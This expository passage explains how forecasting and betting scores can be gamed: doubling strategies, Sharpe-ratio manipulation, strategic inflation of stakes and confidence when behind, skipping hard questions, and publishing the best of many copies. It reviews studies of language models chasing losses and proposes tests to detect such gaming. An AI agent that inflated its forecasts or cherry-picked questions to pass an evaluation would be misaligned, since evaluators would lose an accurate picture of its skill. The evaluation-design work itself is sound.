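1/*n* + (1/*n*)(*s*ᵢ − average score of the others),

where the score *s*ᵢ is one minus the Brier score. These probabilities can't be negative and always add up to one. The agent with the most points wins the prize.

In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning the point if it reports its true belief and 49.4% if it states 95%. Being behind doesn't change this, because an extra point can only help and the best way to get one is to maximize the expected score on that question. The organizer should draw all the lotteries after the last forecast, so that no agent learns early that too few points remain for it to catch up.

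Under the rule, honest reporting is strictly best if learning about one event wouldn't change an agent's beliefs about the others and the scores stay just below 1. If the events are independent, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Questions about different thresholds for the same oil price would violate both the condition on beliefs and the independence condition.

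A simpler version uses a single lottery on one randomly chosen question. It gives agents an incentive to report honestly even when events are related, but the best of ten agents can't win more than 20% of the time.

The main version needs a very large number of questions because the lotteries add so much luck. Suppose one of two agents has a Brier score that is better by 0.02 on average. It has a 51% chance of winning each point, so the contest needs about 6,800 questions before the better agent wins 95% of the time. The problem is worse with more agents. If one of 100 agents is perfect and the other 99 are always completely wrong, the perfect one still has only a 2% chance of winning each point.

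Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number of questions needed grows roughly in line with *n* log *n*, down from the *n*² log *n* in the original proof. They also proposed an alternative in which the organizer picks one winner at random at the end, with each agent's chance proportional to exp(*η* × total score). When *η* is small, one question changes an agent's chance of winning almost in proportion to its score on that question, so an agent gains little by exaggerating. Any forecast further than 4*η* from the agent's belief does worse than some other forecast, whatever the rivals do.

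The table applies their bounds to a contest that should pick, with 95% probability, an agent whose Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. For the alternative rule, this means setting *η* to 0.0025, which keeps forecasts within one percentage point of beliefs.

| Rule | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest anyway | 1,100 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
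| A lottery for every question | 30,000 | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| One weighted draw at the end | 120,000 | 166,000 | 212,000 |

These numbers of questions guarantee the result, but a real contest might need far fewer. Still, the alternative has the better guarantee only with about 40 agents or more. A tolerance of 0.1 is also very loose for comparing modern language models, whose scores often differ by about 0.01. Tightening it to 0.01 would multiply every figure by 100. The 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no questions.

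For repeated pools, Freeman and colleagues could prove low regret only for forecasters that look one round ahead. Frongillo and colleagues use the same method to prove that regret grows no faster than √*T* over *T* rounds even when forecasters plan for the whole contest, as long as none uses a strategy that another strategy always beats.

### Counting profitable periods

An evaluator might instead try to measure consistency by counting how often an agent makes a profit. Suppose an agent with no skill bets at even odds on events that are 50% likely. It stakes 1 unit, doubles its stake after every loss, and stops at its first win or after seven losses. The seven possible stakes run from 1 to 64 units and add up to 127.

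A win at any point recovers the earlier losses and leaves a profit of 1 unit. The agent loses all seven bets with probability 1/128, so 99.2% of its series are profitable. It loses 127 units in each of the other 0.8%, so its expected profit is exactly zero. The probability of twenty profitable series in a row is (127/128)²⁰, or about 0.85.

Even if the agent wins only 47% of its bets, and so loses about half a unit per series on average, it has a 79% chance of making a profit in twenty series in a row.

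A record of twenty profitable series also looks good on metrics that compare stakes with results. In a typical record at fair odds, about 51% of the agent's bets win, but its stake-weighted hit rate is about 58% and its return on the total staked is about 17%. The larger bets won more often only because the agent stopped after each win and the record leaves out the rare series in which the largest bet loses. An evaluator could easily mistake this pattern for evidence that the agent knew which of its bets were good.

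### How fund managers improve a Sharpe ratio

Investors have faced the same problem for decades. They often judge funds by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, observes that managers generally game such measures by taking risks that the standard deviation doesn't capture. The doubling agent does the same, since its risk doesn't show in its returns until the crash.

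Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which strategies give an unskilled manager the highest Sharpe ratio. These strategies earn steady, modest profits and occasionally lose a great deal, much as an insurer does. They cite a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998, apparently helped by selling protection against falls in the stock market. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

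Managers can also raise the ratio by changing their leverage, meaning how far they enlarge their positions with borrowed money, in response to past results. Let *m* be the average excess return so far, *S* the Sharpe ratio so far and *S*\* the best ratio available from now on. The manager should then aim for an average excess return of

*m*(1 + 1/*S*²)/(1 + 1/*S*\*²).

The next table uses a standard deviation so far of 15% and a best available ratio of 0.6.

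| Average excess return so far | Return to aim for | Standard deviation this requires |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | As high as possible | As high as possible |
| 2% | 30.3% | 51% |
| 6% | 11.5% | 19% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 14% |
| 14% | 8.0% | 13% |

Doubling every position leaves a Sharpe ratio unchanged, so the manager can reduce the effect of a poor start by taking bigger positions later. This is similar to putting nearly all the weight on one question. If 40% of the period has passed with an average return of 2%, raising leverage this way increases the expected ratio for the whole period from 0.40 to about 0.45, even though the investments are no better.

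*Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) found the same pattern for managers who trade continuously. It also shows that the strategy harms investors whose horizon is longer than the manager's.

Evidence on whether real fund managers take more risk when they are behind is mixed. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Brown, Harlow and Starks in which mutual funds took more risk after a poor first half of the year, but a later analysis of daily data disputed that finding. Hedge fund managers seemed to take more risk when they trailed other funds, but not when they trailed a fixed benchmark.

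### A measure that past results can't distort

The same four researchers proposed a replacement in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula as

Θ = ln{average of [(1 + *r*)/(1 + *i*)]^(1 − *ρ*)} / [(1 − *ρ*)Δ*t*],

where *r* is the return in each period, *i* the interest rate for that period, Δ*t* the length of a period in years and *ρ* a number that sets how heavily the measure penalizes risk. The researchers used values of *ρ* between 2 and 4.

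The formula has four properties that make it hard to game. It rises with every return, so it rewards real gains. It is concave, so each extra gain adds less than the one before, and leverage and needless risk don't help. It has the form of a power function, which keeps it consistent with standard theories of how markets price risk. Finally, each period adds a separate term to the average, so past results don't affect which choice is best now, and an agent that is behind has no reason to change its stakes.

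As *ρ* approaches 1, the measure becomes the average growth of log wealth above the interest rate, so the growth score from the previous section belongs to the same family.

The measure makes faking a bad policy on average, but a short record can still mislead. Suppose the doubling agent starts each series with 254 units, so a failed series costs it half its bankroll. With *ρ* at 2 and no interest, its score tends to −0.39% per series in the long run, while an agent that never bets scores zero. But 85% of twenty-series records show a profit in every series, and those records score +0.39%.

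Rácz also describes a warning sign called the "doubt ratio", which compares the measure at two values of *ρ*. If raising the penalty for risk hardly changes the result, the record contains suspiciously little risk. Twenty identical profits, for example, would give an infinite doubt ratio. Brown and colleagues found extreme ratios for 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests flagged about 80% of those.

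### Faked track records

Dean Foster and Peyton Young asked whether any pay system could keep out unskilled managers. In an example from Brookings' *Hedge Fund Wizards*, a man called Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat a 4% benchmark by ten percentage points a year for five years. He charges 2% a year plus 20% of the returns above the benchmark.

Oz can keep this promise for a while without any skill. Each year he needs to turn what would have been $1.04 into $1.14. In a fairly priced market, he can buy a bet that does this with probability 1.04/1.14, or 91%, and loses everything otherwise. This gives him a 63% chance of a perfect five-year record. He earns about $4 million in fees in the first year alone if that year's bet succeeds, and his investors bear the loss if a later bet fails.

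Foster and Young (2008), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that if a fee structure has no penalty for poor results, unskilled managers can earn at least as much per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled ones. Several popular reforms don't fix this, including delayed bonuses, making managers invest their own money, and "high water marks", which require a fund to recover past losses before it charges performance fees. Even penalties for poor results aren't enough to separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

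Foster and Young (2010) conclude in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their past returns alone. Clawbacks, which take back bonuses after later losses, work only if investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies.

This is compatible with the existence of a manipulation-proof measure, and *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* contrasts the two. The measure gives the doubling agent a bad score on average because it counts the crash in full. A manager who keeps the fees from good years and leaves after the crash doesn't bear that loss.

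### Which repairs work for AI agents

Fixes that change the score should carry over most easily. An evaluator can drop the pass mark and use the average Brier score, or replace a count of profitable periods with log growth. Both changes rely only on the agent pursuing the score it is given, the same behavior that made the original scores dangerous, so the agent doesn't need to own or fear anything.

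Event lotteries carry over too, but they protect honesty only if the lottery decides the outcome the agent cares about. If the organizer awards the prize by lottery but the developer keeps whichever model has the best raw Brier score, the developer has brought back the winner-take-all contest. A developer who repeatedly keeps the top scorer from a short test will tend to select models that take bigger risks, even if the models don't plan for this.

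Clawbacks, deferred bonuses and personal stakes are less promising. They work on people who will want the money later, and managers also worry about their jobs and reputations. An AI agent may have no money of its own and no memory of earlier runs. A fine described in its instructions deters it only to the extent that training has taught it to avoid fines. A penalty during training can change its behaviour, but if a rare crash never occurs in the training runs, the agent will learn only that doubling its stakes is rewarded. It makes more sense to hold the company that deploys the agent liable, because a financial penalty can deter the company.

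Transparency, which Foster and Young consider essential, is much easier to get from an AI agent than from a hedge fund. The evaluator can record every forecast, price and stake, and can easily spot stakes that double after each loss. It can also run the same agent again on the same question with a different history, which no investor can do with a human manager. If the agent states 60% when it is ahead and 80% when it is behind, and the history tells it nothing about the event or its own skill, its standing has changed its forecast. Running the test both with and without a target would help show whether the agent is responding to the score or chasing losses for some other reason, as language models sometimes seem to do.

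## How language models change their bets after wins and losses

An agent that always bets the same amount stakes a larger share of its bankroll after each loss. If it starts with $100 and bets $10 every time, its stake is 10% of its bankroll at first, about 11% after one loss, and 20% after five losses in a row. An evaluator looking for loss chasing has to separate this arithmetic effect from deliberate strategy, such as betting more to reach a target, and from habits that ignore past results, such as always betting close to the maximum.

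### The slot-machine study

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so players lost an average of 10 cents per dollar staked and the best strategy was not to play. Each model played 3,200 games, starting each one with $100 and playing until it stopped or went broke. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose each stake, from $5 to $100. The researchers also added up to five elements to the prompt, including the true odds, an instruction to set a target and a hint about hidden patterns.

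Let *r*ₜ be the stake in round *t* divided by the bankroll just before the bet. The study's three measures are:

betting aggression = average of min(*r*ₜ, 1)

loss chasing = average of max(0, (*r*ₜ₊₁ − *r*ₜ)/*r*ₜ) over losses followed by another bet

extreme betting = share of rounds in which *r*ₜ is at least 0.5.

One of the sample prompts contains this game history:

| Round | Bankroll | Stake | Result | Share staked | Change after a loss |
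|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | Win | 10.0% | – |
| 2 | $120 | $15 | Loss | 12.5% | – |
| 3 | $105 | $20 | Loss | 19.0% | +52% |
| 4 | $85 | $15 | Loss | 17.6% | −7%, counted as 0 |
| 5 | $70 | $15 | Loss | 21.4% | +21% |

If the model stopped here, it would score 0.16 for betting aggression, 0.25 for loss chasing and 0 for extreme betting. The last rise came only from the smaller balance, because the stake stayed at $15.

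Counting falls as zero also lets random variation raise the loss-chasing score. Suppose an agent flips a coin before each bet to decide whether to stake 10% or 20% of its bankroll. It will double its share a quarter of the time, so it will score 0.25 even though it ignores its results.

After a single loss, the share of bankroll staked rose by 58% on average when the models chose their stakes and by 10% when the stakes were fixed. The 10% rise occurred only because a fixed stake is a larger share of a smaller bankroll. Some of the 58% rise probably has the same cause. Models that chose their stakes bet roughly 30% of their bankroll on average, and repeating the same dollar amount after losing a bet of that size raises the share by 43%. These models' share also rose by 28% after a single win, when repeating the same stake would have lowered it, so they did change their dollar stakes, but not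 only in response to losses.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the arithmetic problem and treat their measure as exposure to risk after a loss, which can rise even if the bet doesn't. A clearer measure of chasing would count falls as well as rises and compare bets made with the same bankroll.

### Larger stakes or longer play

All six models went broke more often when they chose their stakes.

| Model | Went broke, fixed $10 | Went broke, own stakes | Average rounds, fixed | Average rounds, own stakes | Average own stake |
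|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $23.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $44.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $17.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $23.8 |

This comparison favours fixed bets, because a player who starts with $100 and bets $10 at a time has to lose at least ten bets to go broke. With fixed bets, most models stopped long before ten bets. A model can also go bankrupt without chasing losses. In 320 of its 769 bankruptcies, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost everything on its first bet.

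In a second experiment, both groups had the same maximum bet. One group had to stake the maximum every time, while the other could stake any amount up to it. The table shows averages for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all five extras in the prompt.

| Maximum bet | Went broke, fixed | Went broke, own stakes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% | 7.3 |
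| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% | 37.3 |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% | 22.0 |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% | 45.3 |

Being able to bet more can't explain these gaps. With a $70 maximum, Gemini 2.5 Flash played every game in both groups. It staked less per round when it could choose the amount ($47.9 against $64.5), but it played about twice as many rounds and went broke in 62% of games instead of 20%. But the prompt also mattered a great deal, since the two GPT models never went broke in either group when it had none of the extras.

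The most informative experiment gave LLaMA 3.1 8B more freedom one step at a time. The last column shows the average stake multiplied by the average number of rounds.

| Who sets the stake | Went broke | Bet again after first loss | Average stake | Average rounds | Staked per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, $70 every round | 2% | 18% | $67.8 | 1.0 | about $70 |
| Model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $36.6 | 1.9 | about $70 |
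| Model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.9 | 15.9 | about $490 |
| Model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.1 | 15.1 | about $470 |

Bankruptcy jumped only when the model could revise its stake each round. Letting it pick a stake once made little difference, and raising the maximum to $100 made none. But the model also made its smallest bets on average when it could revise its stake. If it lost a $70 bet and couldn't revise its stake, it had $30 left and could only bet all of it or stop. If it could revise its stake, it could make a smaller bet and keep playing.

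Lee and colleagues conclude that the bankruptcies came from betting again after a loss rather than from large stakes. Gambling researchers might call that chasing, but it distorts a stake-weighted metric only if the stakes rise. The experiment shows that LLaMA kept playing a losing game, but not how often it raised its stakes to win money back.

### Targets and stated reasons

The six models also played an investment game in which they could stop or choose among three gambles, all of which lost money on average. Asking the models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximize their reward had almost no effect on its own. The models chose the riskiest gamble 38–42% of the time with a target and 26–32% without one.

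Taking more risk to reach a target can be a good strategy at unfavourable odds, as bold play shows. But the models also raised their targets during play in 25–37% of these games, counting only targets they stated outright. An agent that keeps raising its target loses the main advantage of bold play, the chance to stop early. LLaMA's sixteen medium-sized bets per game on the slot machine don't look like bold play either.

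The models seem to lose partly because they fail to act on the odds. In another test, with a $70 maximum, the researchers told the models that playing the slot machine lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. Among models that chose their own stakes, this cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to zero for Gemma. LLaMA's rate fell from 82% but was still 47%.

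The models often mention winning money back when they explain their bets. In one investment game, GPT-4o-mini justified a new target by citing "the need to recover from the previous loss". On the slot machine, five of the six models used such language more often when they chose their stakes. But a model's account of its betting can be a poor guide to how it bets. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's own risk ratings didn't predict its bet sizes in the expected direction.

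### What the models' internal states add

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma just before each bet. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into simpler features, and tested whether those features could predict how the model would bet. They first removed whatever the bankroll and round number could explain, which takes out much of the arithmetic effect.

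On the slot machine, the features explained 17% of the remaining variation in betting aggression for Gemma and 11% for LLaMA. For loss chasing, the figures were 6% and 11%. These predictions are weak, but the features add some information beyond the betting record. For Gemma, the record alone explained 14% of the variation in betting aggression, and adding the features raised this to 20%.

The researchers then tried to change the bets directly. They took the average difference between the models' internal states in rounds with unusually large bets and rounds with unusually small ones, at the same bankroll and round number. Adding this difference to the internal state made both models bet more, and removing it lowered the share staked by 3.7 points for Gemma and 5.2 for LLaMA. Adding the pattern that best predicted aggressive betting did not have this effect, so a signal that helps an evaluator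 monitor an agent may be useless for controlling it. These experiments show that something besides arithmetic influences the stakes, but not whether it is a reaction to losses or a general tendency to bet boldly.

### Newer models

The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem much less willing to take bad gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. When the gamble was worth less on average than the sure amount, GPT-4o-mini, one of the six slot-machine players, still took it 54% of the time. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two other recent models did so at most 10% of the time. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading reasoning models chose among gambles almost rationally, while conversational models were less predictable.

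In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend across model generations. GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens the same as a sure 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.5, close to the gamble's average payoff of 10. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other leading models, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. A model that maximizes expected value would never play the slot machine, so it couldn't chase losses there. At favourable odds, it would stake as much as it could before and after a loss.

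None of these gambles followed a win or a loss. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, came closer by asking 25 models how much they would bet in their next casino session after various past results. People tend to take more risk after an unsettled loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they still own, and less after a settled one. The models' bets rose with the size of a settled loss, the opposite of the human pattern. This could be loss chasing, but a large number in the prompt may have pulled the answer upwards. The results pool all 25 models, so they don't show which ones behaved this way.

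A poker experiment in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence in the other direction. The researchers cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 while the others kept their full amount. Most models then entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. However, the researchers set these amounts, so the players hadn't lost the chips through their own play.

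The habits and settings of agents that trade or forecast often affect their stakes more than recent results do. T.J. Barton and colleagues found that each step up in a user's risk setting raised a live trading agent's leverage on a position by about 0.4, compared with a typical leverage of 5. Recent profits and losses had no comparable effect. In the World Cup benchmark by Ding and colleagues, Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100, which left it little room to bet more after a loss. GPT-4o was even more rigid in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), betting almost the same share of its points whether the odds in its favour were 6:4 or 9:1. Such an agent doesn't chase losses, but its stakes carry almost no information. In a few KellyBench runs, the models did cut their stakes after losses.

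Looking only at new bets can also miss risks an agent already holds. The simulated traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) tended to sell assets that had risen and keep those that had fallen, and this tendency remained after the researchers accounted for the traders' own price forecasts. A prediction-market agent with the same tendency would keep its losing contracts, and its record might show no increase in stakes.

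A slot machine also differs from forecasting because it offers the same bad bet every round, so a larger stake can't reflect a new belief about the odds. Each forecasting question has its own edge, and an agent may stake more after a loss simply because the next question offers a better bet. The agent may also learn something about its skill from the loss, which would usually be a reason to become less confident.

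Some models become less confident after bad news. In a memory test in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), corrective feedback slightly lowered models' confidence, regardless of whether they had answered correctly. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked eight models to predict whether they would complete a task they were working on. Their confidence generally fell after explicit errors and rose when they reported progress, even when that progress wasn't real. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that models' revisions to their forecasts often went in a different direction from those of human forecasters. A change in confidence after feedback may therefore be a mistake rather than a strategy.

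### Betting on a debate

Confidence can also rise without any win or loss. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten language models debated in pairs over three rounds (opening, rebuttal and closing). After each round, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, and the researchers treated the bets as probabilities. In other versions, the models debated copies of themselves.

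| Type of debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told each has a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Two copies, public bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' stated probabilities of winning should add up to 100%. In debates between different models, they added up to about 146% after the opening and 167% at the end. Both sides finished above 75% in 61.7% of these debates. Evidence should raise one side's confidence by as much as it lowers the other's, so no set of arguments can justify a rise in the average. This is true whoever won, which is useful because the AI judges often disagreed. Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise in the average to about three points.

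*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern when models worked together. Their confidence rose 10.5 points in discussions that ended in a wrong answer and 5.5 points in those that ended in a right one.

Rising confidence in a debate is a different problem from rising stakes after a loss. The debaters didn't know whether they were winning, and they had no losses to win back. They were also betting on the same event each time, with new arguments to consider. After a settled loss, an agent bets on a new event with a smaller bankroll, and the loss usually provides little evidence about that event.

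The two problems also need different remedies. If a debater's confidence rises from 73% to 83%, a Kelly bettor with the same beliefs would raise its stake at even odds from 46% to 66% of its bankroll. The bettor's staking rule would be sound, but the evaluator would need to correct its probabilities. An agent that raises its stakes while its probabilities stay the same needs a better staking rule or a score that doesn't reward betting more to catch up.

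### A test for strategic inflation

Strategic inflation means staking more or stating higher confidence because the score rewards it, without having better information. An evaluator can measure it with the rerun test from the previous section, which changes the agent's past results and the scoring rule but keeps the question and evidence the same.

Suppose the agent has $1,000 and one question left, at a price of 50 cents. It sees ten past forecasts made at even odds, six of which were right. The evaluator chose the stakes for these forecasts. In the "behind" version, the stakes were $10 on each right forecast and $90 on each wrong one, so the agent started with $1,300 and has lost $300. In the "ahead" version, the stakes were $60 on each right forecast and $15 on each wrong one, so it started with $700 and has gained $300. Accuracy and the total staked are the same in both versions, so the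 agent has no reason to judge its skill differently. The current bankrolls are also equal, so bankroll size has no arithmetic effect.

The evaluator pairs each history with two scoring rules. The growth rule rewards expected log growth on the final bet, and the pass mark requires the agent to finish with at least its starting bankroll. Under the growth rule, an agent that believes the event has a 55% chance should stake 10% of its bankroll, whatever its history. Under the pass mark, an agent that is behind must stake at least 30% and win to pass, while one that is ahead is certain to pass if it stakes 30% or less.

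| Behaviour | Growth, ahead | Growth, behind | Pass mark, ahead | Pass mark, behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Loss chasing | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Strategic inflation | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The gap between "behind" and "ahead" under the growth rule measures loss chasing. The same gap under the pass mark, minus the growth-rule gap, measures strategic inflation. In the table, strategic inflation is 20 points for the last agent and zero for the other two.

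The same method works for stated confidence, with the average Brier score in place of log growth and a maximum total Brier score as the pass mark. The two histories must now differ in accuracy, so an honest agent may become less confident after a poor record. That effect should appear under both rules, so the subtraction removes it. If a poor record lowers the agent's forecast from 60% to 57% under the average score but raises it from 60% to 80% under the pass mark, strategic inflation is 20 − (−3) = 23 percentage points.

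Each version should run in a new conversation, so that the agent can't remember the others. With 100 questions, and stakes that vary by about 10 points between identical runs, the standard error is about two points. The prompt should list past results without drawing attention to losing streaks. Some of the slot-machine prompts did draw attention to them, by counting consecutive losses. Every version should also mention the same dollar amounts, in case a large number by itself leads the agent to bet more.

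If the agent stakes 10% in all four versions, it may not have worked out how to meet the pass mark. The evaluator can check by asking it, in a separate conversation, to calculate its chance of passing with stakes of 10% and 30%. If the agent calculates both chances correctly but still stakes 10% when it is behind, it could work out how to game the score but didn't do so.

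## Choosing which questions, accounts and periods count

An agent that passes the test for strategic inflation can still have a misleading record. It may state its honest probability every time but skip the questions it finds hard. Its operator may run twenty copies and publish only the best record, or open a new account after a loss. None of this changes any individual forecast, so a proper scoring rule doesn't discourage it.

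### Answering only the easy questions

As the first section showed, the expected Brier score for stating *f* when the probability is *p* is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the agent's error, and the second is the event's own uncertainty. Being more accurate can't reduce the second term, but *Can you cheat the Brier score?* points out that choosing different events can. That term is 0.25 for a 50% event and about 0.01 for a 99% event. An agent that says 90% for events with a 99% chance has an expected score of 0.018, far better than the 0.25 of an agent that forecasts 50% events perfectly. A rival could beat the average score of the forecasting platform Metaculus just by asking whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2020 instead of before 2030.

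Sempere and Lawsen (2021) calculate in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should, to improve that average, answer only questions whose probability is below 10% or above 90%, even if it knows the exact probability of all the others. Any forecast between 30% and 70% is certain to worsen the average, because it scores more than 0.3² = 0.09 whichever way the question resolves.

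Easy questions also hide overconfidence. If an agent states 100% for 50 events that each have a 99% chance of happening, it has a 61% chance of being right on all 50 and getting a perfect Brier score.

A stake-weighted average lets an agent answer every question and still effectively exclude the forecasts it wants to leave out, by staking nothing or a penny on them. Requiring an answer to every question therefore prevents this only if the evaluator also sets the weights. Small stakes don't distort net profit or log growth.

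### Five ways to score the same agents

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions about events with a 95% chance and 50 hard ones about events with a 60% chance. Agent A knows the exact probabilities. Agent B is off by 5 percentage points on the easy questions and 10 on the hard ones. The crowd's forecast is off by 10 points on the easy questions and 20 on the hard ones. The table shows expected scores, and lower is better for all of them.

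| Score | A answers everything | B answers everything | B skips the hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.144 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Average, minus each event's own uncertainty | 0 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Average, minus the crowd's score on the same questions | −0.025 | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| Total, minus the crowd's score on the same questions | −2.5 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| Average, with the crowd's forecast filled in for skipped questions | 0.144 | 0.150 | 0.165 |

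B is worse than A on every question, but because it skips half of them, its Brier score is about a third of A's (lower is better). If all questions are compulsory, A scores better.

Adjusting for difficulty, as in the second row, also puts A first. But B still gains by skipping, because its errors are smaller on the easy questions. The evaluator also can't observe an event's true probability, so it has to estimate difficulty from something like market prices or other forecasters' scores.

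Comparing the agent's average with the crowd's removes B's reason to skip the hard questions, since its lead over the crowd is larger there. But A can now improve its score from −0.025 to −0.040 by skipping the easy half. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster judged this way should answer only where it expects to beat the crowd by more than its usual margin. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and the agent knows the event is impossible, its lead is only 0.0025, so answering could reduce its average lead.

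A total avoids this problem, because every question where the agent expects to beat the crowd adds to its expected score. But if the evaluator subtracts the average of the others' scores, a total also rewards copying their average forecast, as a weighted-score pool does. One of the paper's two authors, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that under the points system the site used in 2021, a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community median.

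Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in the community median for skipped questions. A filled-in question adds nothing to an agent's total lead over the crowd's forecast, so this method ranks agents exactly as that total does. It also means nobody has to copy the crowd by hand. It seems the best choice when questions can't be compulsory and a reasonable crowd forecast exists. Its main weakness is that it doesn't reward the first forecaster to answer a question.

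### How FutureEval treats skipped questions

FutureEval, the Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, ranks bots by the sum of their "peer scores" across questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* defines a bot's peer score on a question as 100 times the difference between its logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. A skipped question adds zero, the score of an average bot, so skipping lowers a good bot's total and raises a poor one's.

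In the spring 2026 season, the bots futuresearch and winstonBot had average scores high enough for the top five. But futuresearch answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st, while winstonBot answered 137 and finished 21st. Metaculus says it ranks by total score to encourage participation and reduce the influence of luck.

Some skips are accidental. The system rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so a bot's worst forecasts can earn zero instead of a large penalty.

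The number of questions people answer also affects how a bot ranks against them. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. Most of the people it beat had answered no more than three-quarters of the questions. Against only the 54 who had answered more, it also ranked 33rd.

The summer 2026 results avoid this problem by comparing teams on the same questions. Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points, and that luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.935). A gap of 0.26 points means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points, which corresponds to a probability about 18% lower.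 By spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points, and luck could easily explain the change since then (*p* = 0.784).

Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points, so the choice of which bots to count affected the result far more than the gap between the professionals and the best bots did.

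So it matters how the bot team is selected. In the spring, Metaculus picked the ten bots using questions that the professionals didn't answer, then compared the two teams on 99 others. If it had picked the bots using those 99, luck would have inflated the bot team's score. The luckiest of 173 equally skilled bots would finish nearly 9 points above average over 99 questions, judging by how much the spring winner's scores varied between questions.

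### Showing the best of twenty copies

An operator can exploit the same kind of luck. Suppose it runs twenty copies of an agent with no skill, and an evaluator accepts an agent as skilled if luck alone would produce a record that good only 5% of the time. If the copies' results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Copies of one model often make the same forecasts, though. Suppose all twenty copies place the same 100 bets on coin flips at even odds, and each copy randomly stakes either $10 or $100 on every bet. The chance that at least one passes is then about 29%. Even if exactly half the bets win, so that flat stakes earn nothing, the best copy's return will average about 15% of the total staked. That copy will appear to be good at sizing its bets because it beat flat stakes on the same bets.

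An evaluator who knows that twenty copies ran can require stronger evidence from each. If each copy has to pass at the 0.25% level, the chance that one or more copies without skill pass is at most 5%. *The Copier Line* addresses the same problem on ForecastBench, where 442 of 527 entries scored worse than the market price they had seen and none demonstrably beat it. If all 527 had been exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still have passed a separate 5% test for being better.

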